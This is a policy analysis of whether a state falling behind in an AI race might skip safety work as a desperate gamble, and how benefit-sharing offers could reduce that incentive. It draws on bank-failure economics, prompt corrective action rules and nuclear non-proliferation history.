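# Reducing a losing state's incentive to gamble through benefit-sharing and reassurance

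## Why a losing state may gamble, and what an offer can change

Gambling for resurrection means taking a risk that is bad on average because the actor is about to lose and only a lucky outcome can save it. Economists use the term for failing banks, and political scientists use it for governments that fight on in wars they are losing. The same reasoning may apply to a race between states to develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The state that is behind, the laggard, might skip safety work or deploy a system it does not understand, because a failed gamble would leave it little worse off than simply losing to the state ahead, the leader.

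If the prospect of defeat drives a state to gamble, an obvious remedy is to make defeat less harmful. The leader could promise the losing state part of the income from AI, access to the technology, or a guarantee against attack. Such offers lower the stakes, meaning the difference between what a state gets if it wins and what it gets if it loses. Whether this would stop the gamble depends a good deal on what the losing state receives if it gambles anyway and fails, which the offer may not mention.

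### Failing banks and losing wars

A well-known banking example comes from the United States in the 1980s. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took short-term deposits and used them to make long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates rose sharply at the end of the 1970s, thrifts had to pay more for deposits while their old mortgages earned the same. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with assets of $220 billion were insolvent, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, the federal insurer of bank deposits. Closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the thrifts' own insurance fund held $6.3 billion, so regulators let many insolvent thrifts stay open.

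The owners of an insolvent thrift had none of their own money left in it. If a risky loan paid off, they owned a solvent business again, and if it went bad, the loss fell on the insurance fund and in the end on taxpayers. Robinson's *Savings and Loan Crisis* describes how these "zombies" raised the interest they paid to attract new deposits, then put the money into ever riskier projects. The FDIC puts the final cost of the crisis at about $160 billion. Gambling by insolvent thrifts does not account for all of that cost, since Robinson also describes fraud, inexperienced new owners, weak supervision and a slump in overbuilt property markets.

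There is also evidence that distressed banks often reduce risk instead of gambling. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) found that distressed US banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014 slowed their lending, issued new shares, cut dividends and lowered deposit rates. The banks cut back to a similar extent in both periods even though regulation differed greatly, which suggests that regulators' orders were not the main reason. They may have behaved differently from the thrifts because a distressed bank can still have something to protect, such as its franchise value (the future income it forfeits if it fails), whereas the owners of a zombie thrift had already lost their stake. If so, an actor in trouble gambles only when it is also close to having nothing left to lose.

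The mechanism is slightly different in war. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, start from the fact that a head of government knows far more than the public about whether a foreign war is a good idea. Citizens can see how the war turns out but mostly cannot judge whether it was sensible to begin with, so they remove executives who get bad results. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars, but it also discourages executives from ending a war that is going badly. An executive who stops the war loses office, while one who fights on has some chance of keeping it and, if defeated, loses it later. The executive therefore continues a war that a well-informed public would end.

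Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, derive the same behaviour from a model without hidden information. Everyone knows how the war is going, and rulers need the backing of at least half of the people who keep them in power. The paper's historical case is Germany's decision in January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant also sinking neutral ships trading with Britain.

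By the end of 1916 the German high command expected to lose a long war. A submarine campaign might cut British shipping enough to force negotiations within months, but it would probably also bring the United States into the war against Germany. After a meeting on 8 January 1917, Field Marshal Hindenburg noted that the generals expected war with America. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg, who had long opposed the campaign as an all-or-nothing gamble, asked where Germany would stand if the admirals were wrong. The Admiralty replied by asking where he expected to stand in the autumn without the submarines, when exhaustion would force Germany to beg for peace. This reply defended the campaign only by pointing to how bad the alternative looked, without estimating the chance of success. The government approved the campaign on 9 January, and on 2 April President Wilson asked Congress to declare war.

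British leaders knew that Germany might take this gamble. On 19 December 1916, three weeks before Germany decided on it, Prime Minister Lloyd George nonetheless demanded complete restitution, full reparation and "effectual guarantees", which his government knew Germany would refuse. In Goemans and Fey's model, a losing ruler accepts only terms worth at least as much as the gamble, and such terms are better than anything the war would bring on its present course. To prevent the gamble, the winning side has to concede this extra amount, the "bargaining premium". It will do so when a modest concession is enough to keep the losing ruler in power. When the ruler needs a great deal, the winning side may prefer to let the gamble happen, and Goemans and Fey interpret Britain's choice this way. They picked this case for its importance, so it shows that the mechanism can operate but not how often it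 does.

### Why the shape of the payoff matters

An actor's payoff can be drawn as a line on a graph, with results running from catastrophe on the left through defeat to victory on the right, and the height of the line showing the payoff. For the owners of an insolvent thrift, the line is flat along the bottom up to the point where the thrift becomes solvent, because they cannot lose more than they put in, and it rises from there. An owner at that point gains from a step to the right and loses nothing from an equal step to the left. Economists call a payoff like this convex. Its holder gains more from good luck than they lose from equally bad luck, so they prefer more risk.

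*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) illustrates the mechanism with a simple example. An agent can take a certain payoff of 1 or flip a coin, with equal chances of gaining 10 or losing 10. The flip is worth zero on average, so the certain payoff is better. But if losing puts the agent out of business and it never has to cover the loss, the flip is worth 5 to the agent (half of 10), so it flips. This choice is rational for the agent, even though the option is more uncertain and, counting the full loss, worse on average.

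The general rule is in Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, a paper about how to pay someone who can secretly add risk to his results without changing their average. Take any result x. Look for a worse result w and a better result z, with a probability p of the better one, such that

(1 − p)w + pz = x.

The gamble between w and z then has the same average result as x. If the average of the payoffs at w and z is higher than the payoff at x, the agent takes the gamble. This happens wherever a straight line between two points on the payoff curve passes above the curve. If the curve is flat and then rises, any line from the flat part to the rising part passes above the corner.

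In Goemans and Fey's model, a ruler wants to stay in office. As the war goes better, the chance of doing so barely changes at first, then climbs steeply around the point where half the supporters are satisfied, and levels off once the ruler is safe. The same ruler therefore seeks risk when losing and avoids it when winning, even without a taste for danger.

Some people who think about AI believe that a race to build it has the flat-then-rising shape. They think the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Coming second would then be worth little, and the laggard would see an accident with a hastily built system as hardly worse than losing. Because safety work takes time, dropping it improves the laggard's chance of coming first. The example below assumes this shape.

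### A numerical example

Suppose a laggard values winning the race at W = 100, losing it at L = 0 and causing a disaster at D = 0. It can follow one of two paths.

On the careful path it wins 10% of the time and loses 90% of the time. On the reckless path it causes a disaster 30% of the time. In the other 70% of cases it wins three times out of ten, which comes to 21% overall, and it loses in the remaining 49%. The two paths are worth

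careful: 0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × 0 = 10

reckless: 0.21 × 100 + 0.49 × 0 + 0.30 × 0 = 21

so the state gambles. Recklessness roughly doubles its chance of winning, and the 30% chance of disaster costs it nothing by its own reckoning, because it puts disaster and defeat at the same value. Other countries may put them very far apart, and that is where the poor average result lies.

If the laggard in this example thought disaster so much worse than defeat that D fell below about −36.7, the reckless path would be worth less than 10 and the state would stay careful without any offer. It would also have no reason to gamble if it were less far behind, so that the careful path won more than 21% of the time while the reckless odds stayed the same.

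Suppose the leader offers something that raises L, the value of losing. The careful path is worth 10 + 0.9L. The value of the reckless path depends on whether the benefit survives a disaster.

Take first a benefit that disaster destroys, so that D stays at 0. The reckless path is then worth 21 + 0.49L, and the state gambles as long as

21 + 0.49L > 10 + 0.9L,

which simplifies to 11 > 0.41L, or L below about 26.8. Above that value the careful path is better. A promise worth a little over a quarter of victory is enough to stop this gamble.

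Then take an unconditional floor, a minimum that the loser receives whatever happens, even after its own gamble has failed. Now D = L, and the reckless path is worth 21 + 0.49L + 0.30L, or 21 + 0.79L. The state gambles as long as

21 + 0.79L > 10 + 0.9L,

which simplifies to 11 > 0.11L, or L below 100. The gamble stays attractive at every value of L below the value of winning. The leader would have to make losing as good as winning before the laggard had no reason to gamble.

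| Value of losing (L) | Careful path | Reckless path, if disaster destroys the benefit | Reckless path, with an unconditional floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 21 | 21 |
| 20 | 28 | 30.8 | 36.8 |
| 30 | 37 | 35.7 | 44.7 |
| 50 | 55 | 45.5 | 60.5 |
| 90 | 91 | 65.1 | 92.1 |

It is easier to see why the two results differ so much by following the probabilities. A state that switches from careful to reckless takes 41 percentage points of probability away from defeat. Of these, 11 go to victory and 30 go to disaster. So the state gambles when

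0.11 × (W − L) > 0.30 × (L − D).

The left side is what the gamble adds, which is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the stakes of losing. The right side is what the gamble puts at risk, which is the chance of disaster multiplied by what the state forfeits when an ordinary defeat turns into a disaster. A benefit that disaster destroys makes the left side smaller and the right side larger. An unconditional floor also makes the left side smaller, but it holds the right side at zero, so any positive value on the left is enough to make the gamble worthwhile.

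A disaster may destroy only part of the benefit from a real offer. It might close a shared laboratory, for instance, but leave the money already in the laggard's bank account. If half of the benefit survived, the laggard would stop gambling once L passed about 42.3.

Research on banks offers a parallel to the floor. *Liquidation, Bailout, and Bail-In* compares ways of dealing with an insolvent bank. In its model, the bank's insiders have the strongest incentive to risk insolvency when they expect a bailout and the weakest when they expect liquidation. As in the example, this is because they lose relatively little if the bank fails and is bailed out. Trying to calm a desperate state by promising to look after it in every circumstance is close to offering it a bailout.

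### Three things an offer may do

An offer may narrow the gap between winning and losing, give the laggard something to lose, or make its payoff proportional to results. People who talk about lowering the stakes often mean all three at once, though the three have quite different effects.

Narrowing the gap weakens the motive to gamble but does not remove it. With an unconditional floor of 90, the reckless path is worth 92.1 and the careful one 91, so the advantage of gambling shrinks from 11 to 1.1. With so little to gain, even a small drawback that the example omits, such as the expense of a crash programme or the anger of allies, could make the careful path the better choice. Without such a drawback, gambling remains slightly better, and a floor of 90 is an enormous promise.

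Giving the laggard something to lose changes the other side of the inequality. The laggard must have the benefit after an ordinary defeat but not after a failed gamble. If the benefit is a share of an economy, a disaster that wrecks that economy may be enough to remove it. Otherwise the benefit has to be conditional, meaning that the giver withdraws it on finding that the recipient has broken the terms. The laggard must then believe that the giver will deliver the benefit if the laggard complies and withdraw it if the giver finds a violation.

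The law has sometimes pursued the same goal by making failure cost more. Under limited liability, shareholders can normally lose only what they invested. The Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks’ Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* describes older rules that went further. Under double liability, the holder of a share with a face value of $100 might have to pay up to another $100 toward a failed bank's debts, and under triple liability up to $200. Unlimited liability had no ceiling. In the example, rules like these would push D below zero, and a D below −36.7 would stop the gamble even with no benefit. It is hard to imagine who would collect the money from a state after an AI disaster, which is one reason to look at benefits the state already enjoys and could forfeit.

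Both of these changes can stop a particular gamble while leaving the payoff convex. Suppose that L is 30 and disaster destroys the benefit. The reckless path in the example is then worth less than the alternative, at 35.7 against 37. But if the laggard is certain to lose and finds another gamble with an even chance of victory or disaster, it will take that gamble, which is worth 50, over defeat, which is worth 30. The offer stopped the first gamble only because that gamble's odds were poor. The same seems to hold for banks. In *Liquidation, Bailout, and Bail-In*, limited liability still gives insiders reasons to risk a crash under liquidation, when they have no bailout to rely on.

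Only payoffs proportional to results remove the convexity itself. Suppose a disaster does as much damage as a victory does good, so that results score +100 for victory, 0 for defeat and −100 for disaster. A proportional payoff then falls in equal steps, from 100 after victory to 50 after defeat and 0 after disaster. The line on the graph is now straight, so an even chance of victory or disaster is worth 50, the same as certain defeat, and the laggard gains nothing from risk as such. It will avoid the reckless path of the example by a wide margin, because that path is worth 45.5 and the alternative is worth 55. In practice, the offer might combine a fixed payment with a stake in whatever AI produces overall, and the stake would lose value when things go wrong.

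Barron and colleagues reach a similar answer for contracts. When the agent is risk-neutral, has limited liability and can add risk at no cost, the best contract is a straight line, because any upward bend invites gambling. When adding risk is costly to the agent, the best contract may bend upward a little, but not enough to make gambling worthwhile. A benefit just above 26.8 is like this second contract. It is smaller than 50, but it relies on the giver knowing roughly which gambles are available to the laggard and how bad their odds are. A giver who does not know this would have to offer something closer to the straight line.

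A leader might instead pay the laggard to leave the race. The laggard's careful path is worth only 10 to it, but it would not quit for less than 21 because it can always gamble. The extra 11 corresponds to the bargaining premium that Britain declined to offer in December 1916. The payment has to stop if the laggard takes the money and gambles anyway, or it becomes another floor.

### What the example assumes

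The laggard in the example is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average payoff, so a 10% chance of 100 is as good to it as a certain 10. A cautious state would need a smaller offer. If a state's satisfaction grows only with the square root of its payoff, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before, the benefit that disaster would destroy needs to be only about 7.2, instead of 26.8, to stop the gamble. A state that liked risk would need a larger benefit, about 51.8 if its satisfaction grew with the square of the payoff. The figure of 26.8 should therefore not be given much weight.

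The result for the unconditional floor is more robust. With the floor in place, a disaster yields the same payoff as a defeat, so the only possible payoffs are W and L. The reckless path gives a 21% chance of W, and the careful path gives 10%. Anyone who prefers W to L will therefore choose the reckless path, however risk-averse they are.

The example also has only one decision-maker. The leader never reacts to what the laggard does, a limitation that formal models of AI races try to address. The example treats the laggard as a single actor with one set of payoffs, but in the war cases the people who chose to gamble were protecting their own positions. Rulers may have little to lose even when their country has a great deal to lose.

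The collapse of Barings, a London merchant bank, in February 1995 is an extreme case of this split. Nick Leeson, who ran its futures business in Singapore, had been making unauthorised trades and hiding the losses. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), the hidden losses were a little over £200 million at the end of 1994, against recorded capital of about £350 million, so the bank might have survived if its managers had found out then. Two months later the losses had reached £827 million. The bank, which was over 230 years old, had every reason to stop, but Leeson plausibly had much less, because he faced ruin on discovery whatever the amount. Rewarding the bank's owners for prudence would not have changed his position, since they did not know there was a decision to make. A benefit paid to a laggard's treasury could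 fail in the same way if the person who decides to skip the safety tests is a minister or the head of a laboratory who expects to be ruined anyway once the race is lost.

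## How bank regulators step in before a failing bank gambles

Bank supervisors routinely deal with owners who have almost nothing left to lose. In the United States, their main legal tool for this is prompt corrective action (PCA), which requires them to impose specified restrictions as a bank's capital falls and to close the bank before the capital is gone. PCA takes the riskiest decisions away from owners while they still have some of their own money in the bank, but it does nothing to make failure easier for them.

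### Why the owners of a weak bank like risk

A bank's capital, or equity, is what its owners would have left if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts. Suppose a bank has loans worth 100 and owes depositors 99, so its equity is 1. The owners can keep these loans, which will certainly bring in 100, or swap them for riskier loans with an even chance of bringing in 104 or 90. The riskier loans bring in 97 on average, so the swap wastes 3.

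| | Safe loans | Risky loans succeed | Risky loans fail | Risky loans on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans bring in | 100 | 104 | 90 | 97 |
| Owners receive | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Insurance fund pays | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |

The owners gain 1.5 on average from the swap and the deposit insurance fund loses 4.5. Limited liability means the owners don't have to cover the missing 9 after a failure. Deposit insurance protects the depositors, so they have little reason to object. Without insurance, depositors would need 108 after a success to make up for receiving only 90 after a failure. The loans never bring in more than 104, so nobody would finance the gamble.

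Economists call this problem moral hazard, meaning that people take more risk when somebody else bears part of the loss. *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) traces the standard analysis to Robert Merton, who showed in 1977 that deposit insurance works like a put option, a right to sell something at a fixed price. The owners can in effect sell a failed bank to the insurer for the amount it owes depositors. Like other options, this one is worth more when the outcome is less certain.

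Owners with more equity would refuse the same swap. If the bank owed depositors 94, its owners would have 6 with the safe loans and an even chance of 10 or nothing with the risky ones, which is worth 5 on average. For equity of e, the gamble is worth (e + 4)/2, which is more than e only when e is below 4. The cut-off depends on the gamble, but when the odds are even and failure wipes the owners out, they will want to gamble whenever the possible gain is larger than their equity.

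The insolvent thrifts that regulators left open in the 1980s were well below any such cut-off. Supervision of ordinary banks also weakened. The FDIC's *Bank Examination and Enforcement*, a study of bank supervision from 1980 to 1994, reports that the number of federal and state examiners fell by 14% between 1979 and 1984. The average time between examinations of a bank rose from 379 days in 1979 to 609 in 1986. Meanwhile, the number of problem banks, those with either of the two worst examiner ratings, grew from 217 in 1980 to 1,140 in 1985.

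More than 2,900 insured banks and thrifts failed in the 1980s and early 1990s, according to *Deposit Insurance* (2007), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Congress blamed the regulatory agencies for forbearance, which meant letting weak institutions keep operating in the hope that they would recover, although Congress had itself ordered several forbearance programmes during the 1980s, as the FDIC study points out. In 1991 it passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act, which introduced prompt corrective action (PCA).

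### Prompt corrective action, step by step

The aim of PCA, in the words of the U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action*, is to resolve banks' problems "at the least possible long-term loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund". Supervisors sort banks into five categories by their capital ratios. Three of the ratios divide capital by risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones, and they differ in how strictly they define capital. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets without any weighting. These are the main thresholds in the FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a chapter of its enforcement manual:

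| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% |

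A bank has to pass every test to count as well or adequately capitalized. A separate test puts a bank in the lowest category, critically undercapitalized, if its tangible equity, a narrow measure of the owners' stake, is 2% of total assets or less.

With narrow exceptions, even a healthy bank may not pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized. A bank that drops below the top capital category also faces limits on the interest it can offer and the deposits it can take through brokers.

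A bank that becomes undercapitalized must stop paying dividends and generally has 45 days to submit a plan to restore its capital. The plan may not appreciably increase the bank's risk, and any company that controls the bank must guarantee that the bank will follow it. Until it restores its capital, the bank can grow only within tight limits, and it needs permission to buy another business, open branches or enter a new line of business.

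When a bank is significantly undercapitalized or has failed to produce an acceptable plan, supervisors must add at least one measure from a longer list. By default, they restrict the bank's dealings with affiliated companies, cap its deposit rates and make it raise capital, by selling new shares or otherwise. They can also order it to shrink, forbid activities they consider too risky, or dismiss directors and senior executives. Bonuses and pay rises for senior executives need approval. The FDIC notes that an executive who has done the bank no harm may still be dismissed because somebody better qualified might restore its capital.

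Once a bank is critically undercapitalized, it needs permission for any major transaction outside its usual business, for lending to highly indebted borrowers and for changing its accounting methods. Supervisors have 90 days to appoint a receiver or conservator, who takes control of the bank, or to document why another course would better serve the law's purpose. A decision to take another course expires after 90 days unless they renew it. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category, they must appoint a receiver. The only exception is for a bank that has positive net worth, is profitable or improving, is carrying out its plan and is reducing its bad loans, and the heads of both its supervisor and the FDIC must certify that they do not expect it to fail.

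Several of these rules block the method zombie thrifts used, because a bank under PCA cannot easily bid for deposits or grow quickly if it gets them. The restrictions are meant to take effect while the owners still have a reason to be careful. In the example, the growth limit would have applied once the bank's equity fell below 4, which is also where the risky loans became attractive, though that match is a coincidence of the numbers.

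Owners receive no reward at any step for doing badly. They can put in more money or sell the bank while it is still worth something. If they do neither, the receiver takes the bank from them and the insurer protects the depositors. This is the opposite of the unconditional floor, where the actor who chooses the gamble also gets the protection.

### Making the future worth protecting

Another way to discourage gambling is to give a bank a profitable future, since franchise value can restrain owners even when they have little capital. Call this value F. In the example, owners who stay with the safe loans keep e + F, while the gamble gives them an even chance of e + F + 4 or nothing. They gamble only if

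(e + F + 4)/2 > e + F,

which simplifies to e + F < 4. A bank with equity of 1 therefore behaves itself if its franchise is worth more than 3. One unit of franchise value does the same work as one unit of capital.

Michael Keeley used this idea in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) to explain why deposit insurance, which the United States adopted in the 1930s, caused so little trouble for decades. Restrictions on competition had made the right to run a bank valuable. When competition increased, that right lost value, and banks had less reason to avoid failure. Keeley found that large bank holding companies with more market power held more capital and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought they were safer.

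Thomas Hellmann, Kevin Murdock and Joseph Stiglitz developed the argument in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (2000). Their model shows that capital requirements can encourage gambling. Capital is expensive for a bank to hold, so a requirement that raises e also reduces future profits and therefore F. In the example, a rule that added 1 to e but subtracted 2 from F would make gambling more tempting. They proposed combining capital requirements with a ceiling on deposit interest rates, so that banks do not compete away the profits that keep them cautious. Depositors would earn less interest under this policy.

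Franchise value resembles the benefit that disaster destroys in the running example. For a state, it might be access to foreign AI chips that the supplier could cut off. But franchise value only restrains owners who expect caution to preserve it. If a thrift will close however carefully its owners run it, they have no future profits to protect, and F drops out of the comparison. A promise of benefits to a laggard has the same weakness if the laggard believes the benefits will stop once it has lost.

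### Whether distressed banks gamble

The weight to give the finding that distressed banks often reduce risk depends on which banks count as distressed. Ben-David and colleagues classed a bank as distressed in a given quarter if it was in the worst tenth of banks on both its ratio of equity to assets and its distance from default (which compares the bank's cushion against losses with how much its earnings vary). This definition covered 4.1% of observations in 1985–1994 and 3.1% in 2005–2014. It does identify banks in real danger, since distress added about 18 percentage points to the chance of failing within three years in the earlier period and 19 in the later one, when the usual chance was around 2%.

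A year later, these banks had on average raised their equity ratio by about 0.8 percentage points outside a crisis, and by less during one. Their earnings had become steadier and their share of bad loans had fallen. They had also reduced lending to their own executives. Such lending is one way managers might exploit a bank before it collapses.

Such averages could mislead if the gamblers had already failed and left the sample. Ben-David and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis over a single quarter, when fewer banks would have dropped out, and found much the same. They also found that the banks that did fail were shrinking in their last quarters and had cut their dividends to zero, like the survivors. Their equity ratios still fell sharply because they made large losses and mostly did not raise new capital.

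The FDIC found a similar pattern in a sample of 3,191 problem banks from 1980 to 1994. For banks with the second-worst rating, median asset growth was falling before the examination that led to the rating or to a formal order, and it was generally negative afterwards. Dividend cuts and injections of new capital also began before the examination and usually accelerated in the year after it. Banks under formal orders changed the most, though they may also have been in worse condition. The FDIC could not tell how much of the change came from supervisors, markets or the banks' own managers.

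A bank can become riskier as it shrinks. Joe Peek, an economist whose remarks on the FDIC study appear alongside Alton Gilbert's in *Comment on Examination and Enforcement*, pointed out that a bank in a hurry to shrink sells whatever will fetch a decent price, so the loans it keeps may be its worst. Peek also suspected that when institutions did make a second bet to recover from a first, they were more often savings and loans than commercial banks.

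That suspicion fits the idea that an actor gambles only when it has almost nothing left to lose. Managers who want to keep their jobs and examiners who check the books may also keep a distressed bank from gambling. Evidence from distressed banks is a weaker guide to actors with nothing left to lose, since few banks stay open for long in that condition. Ben-David and colleagues also allow that some distressed banks may gamble while the average one does not, and that banks might have cut risk further without the safety net.

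Averages are also of limited use when a few cases cause most of the harm. The FDIC estimated how much it would have saved by closing banks on PCA's timetable in the 1980s, and six large banks accounted for about 60% of the savings. Knowing that most distressed banks cut risk would give some comfort to an insurer of thousands of banks, but less in a race with only one or two laggards.

### What PCA has achieved

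The same estimate suggests PCA would have saved little in the 1980s. The FDIC found that 343 banks, about a fifth of those that failed between 1980 and 1992, stayed open longer than PCA would have allowed, by an average of 174 days. Closing them on time would have saved roughly $825 million, or 2% of the cost of all bank failures in the period. Gilbert, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, thought even this figure was too high, because supervisors who closed banks faster would have had less time to find buyers for them.

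When PCA would have forced the 343 banks to close, they had combined assets of $88 billion and combined equity of $220 million, or a quarter of 1% of assets. Their owners would have had almost nothing left to lose by then, and many losses on the banks' loans had not yet been recorded in the accounts. The closure rule by itself would have come too late to keep the owners careful, so the restrictions in the higher categories probably matter more for that purpose. Supervisors also often acted before the rule would have required it. Of the 127 FDIC-supervised banks that PCA would have closed sooner, 101 were already under formal orders, on average 419 days before the PCA closure date.

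Stricter closure rules can also close banks that would have survived. Another 143 problem banks, with $11 billion in assets, fell below the 2% line and survived. PCA might have closed them, though many raised new capital within a year and probably would have under PCA too.

GAO examined 18 banks and thrifts that went through PCA between 2001 and 2005 and found that 15 recovered, merged or closed without costing the insurance fund anything. The other three failed and cost the fund $1 million, $5 million and $93 million. The accounts of Southern Pacific Bank, the most expensive failure, overstated income and capital, and its reported ratio never fell low enough for the closure rule to apply. The economy was strong during these years, and the sample was too small and selective to represent all banks.

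The financial crisis was a much harder test of prompt corrective action (PCA). GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) covered 569 banks that fell into the bottom three capital categories between the start of 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the deposit insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without going through PCA, with a median loss of 29.1%. After GAO adjusted for the banks' condition before failure, losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower for banks that had gone through PCA, a difference that could be due to chance.

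A rough comparison with the period before PCA is also discouraging. The FDIC's figures imply that the 343 late closures cost about $10 billion, or around 12% of the banks' assets. The 157 banks that failed in 2010 had assets of about $93 billion, and their failures cost an estimated $24 billion, or 26%. This makes it hard to argue that PCA solved the problem, but it doesn't show that PCA made losses worse, because the two crises differed and a few large banks heavily affect the earlier figure.

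PCA may still have had benefits that these comparisons miss. FDIC officials told GAO that banks hold extra capital to stay above the thresholds, and a bank that never gets into trouble does not appear in the statistics on failures. State regulators also found it easier to close a bank, despite pressure to spare it, when federal law gave them a deadline.

Much of the trouble is that capital falls late. A loan can go bad well before the bank records the loss, and only the recorded loss reduces capital. Supervisors generally knew which banks were weak. Of 252 banks that failed between 2008 and September 2010, more than 80% had been on a supervisor's watch list within the two years before failure, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But GAO found that in many cases supervisors took no formal action, or acted only days before the bank entered PCA or failed.

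The same thing happened in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed at an estimated cost to the fund of $22.5 billion. Between 2019 and 2021 their assets had grown by 198% and 134%, compared with a median of 33% for similar banks, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). Both relied heavily on deposits above the insurance limit, which depositors tend to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. Yet both had strong capital ratios in 2022, according to GAO's *After 2023 Bank Failures—Here's Our Roadmap for Improving Bank Oversight* (2025). The FDIC began enforcement action against Signature the day before it failed.

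These two banks took their risks while they were growing and apparently healthy, so they were not obviously gambling for resurrection. Gilbert had warned in the 1990s that risk-taking by profitable, well-capitalized banks was the most important challenge for supervisors. A policy aimed only at desperate actors would not address this kind of risk.

GAO has asked Congress to add triggers that do not depend on capital, such as heavy concentration in one kind of asset or poor management. Congress had not acted as of February 2026. In 2017 the Reserve Bank of India, which supervises the country's banks, made a similar change to its own PCA framework, so that low capital, a high share of bad loans or several years of losses could each trigger restrictions. By early 2018, 11 of the 21 state-owned banks were under the framework. The government then put large amounts of new capital into these banks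 and merged several of them, so it is hard to tell how much the restrictions achieved. The Indian case also shows that when a government owns banks and will not let them close, PCA still restricts them but the threat of closure is largely gone.

### Replacing the bank with a state

Prompt corrective action (PCA) relies on a threshold that supervisors can measure, an authority with no stake in the bank's business, and the power to take the bank over. None of these exists in a usable form for a rival state in an AI race.

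A bank's financial health is hard to measure, even though banks must file accounts every quarter and let examiners read their loan files. Southern Pacific never reported a critical capital ratio, and another bank in GAO's sample, Rock Hill Bank and Trust, went from well capitalized to critically undercapitalized between the end of March and the end of June 2002. Measuring how far one state is behind another in AI is harder, because there is no agreed unit and a state can hide both its progress and its failures. The decision to gamble also depends on how far behind a state's leaders believe they are and how bad they expect defeat to be, which an inspector cannot learn from accounts.

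Finding a neutral authority would be harder still. Even agencies of the same country closed banks at different speeds. In the six states with the most closures, the federal agency that charters national banks closed 38% of its failed banks later than PCA would have allowed, compared with 17% for state regulators. Part of the reason was a federal rule that a bank had to exhaust its capital before it could be closed, but the FDIC also mentions that an agency may feel some allegiance to banks it chartered, while the insurer wants them closed early because it pays for delay. In an AI race, the leader is the country best able to restrain the laggard, and it benefits from doing so whether or not the laggard was about to act recklessly. The laggard would therefore have good reason to treat any threshold the leader announced as a pretext.

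A regulator's power to close a bank has no peaceful equivalent between states. A receiver can take over a bank because courts and police would enforce the order and the bank has no army. The nearest equivalent for a state is an attack or the overthrow of its government, which may be exactly what the laggard fears. A threat to intervene at some fixed point could therefore lead the laggard to gamble before it reached that point. Supervisors can also dismiss a bank's executives, who might otherwise gamble to save their jobs, but threatening to remove a foreign ruler gives that ruler another reason to gamble.

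Mistakes also do far more harm when dealing with states than with banks. GAO describes choosing a trigger as a trade-off between intervening in healthy banks and missing troubled ones. Closing a sound local bank by mistake hurts its owners, its borrowers and perhaps its town, but treating a cautious state as a desperate one might start the crisis that the policy was supposed to prevent.

Banks, however, submit to inspection and PCA in return for deposit insurance, which is valuable to them. A state has made no comparable bargain, but it could accept inspections and limits in exchange for something it wanted. The arrangement would depend on what the state would lose by leaving, since nobody could force it to stay.

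The advice that carries over best is to act before the laggard has nothing left to lose, while the careful path still gives it a good chance of winning. At that stage, the laggard still has a reason to accept a benefit or a restriction. Once the laggard is certain that it has lost, the leader has to create such a reason, and by then the laggard may not believe the leader's promises.

The banking record also suggests that noticing the problem early will not be enough. Supervisors had most of the failing banks on their lists for well over a year and often delayed acting. A leader would also be tempted to wait, because a laggard that is still behaving carefully gives it little reason to make concessions. The leader could reduce this temptation by deciding in advance which signs of trouble would prompt an offer, and by choosing signs that appear earlier than the equivalent of a bank's capital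 ratio.

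## Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty: peaceful technology in return for restraint

Since the 1950s, countries with nuclear technology have helped others build civilian reactors in return for promises not to make bombs, or at least not to use the help to make them. This exchange seems to have helped persuade several states to do without nuclear weapons. But hardly any of those states were racing a rival, so the record is weaker evidence of what a state losing such a race would do.

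### From the Baruch Plan to the treaty

The earliest proposal involved a race. In June 1946 the United States was the only country with the bomb, and its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations to give up that monopoly. A new international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material, and would promote peaceful uses. The plan grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, an American government study that recommended such drastic control because weapons and civilian energy depend on the same industry and technology (quoted in Miller 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*).

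The Soviet Union, which was then behind, would have had to stop its own bomb project and admit inspectors. It could not have used its Security Council veto to protect a violator from punishment. The United States would have disposed of its bombs only after the controls were in place. Soviet diplomats wanted the bomb banned and existing stocks destroyed first. Each government was asking the other to rely on a promise, and the talks failed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

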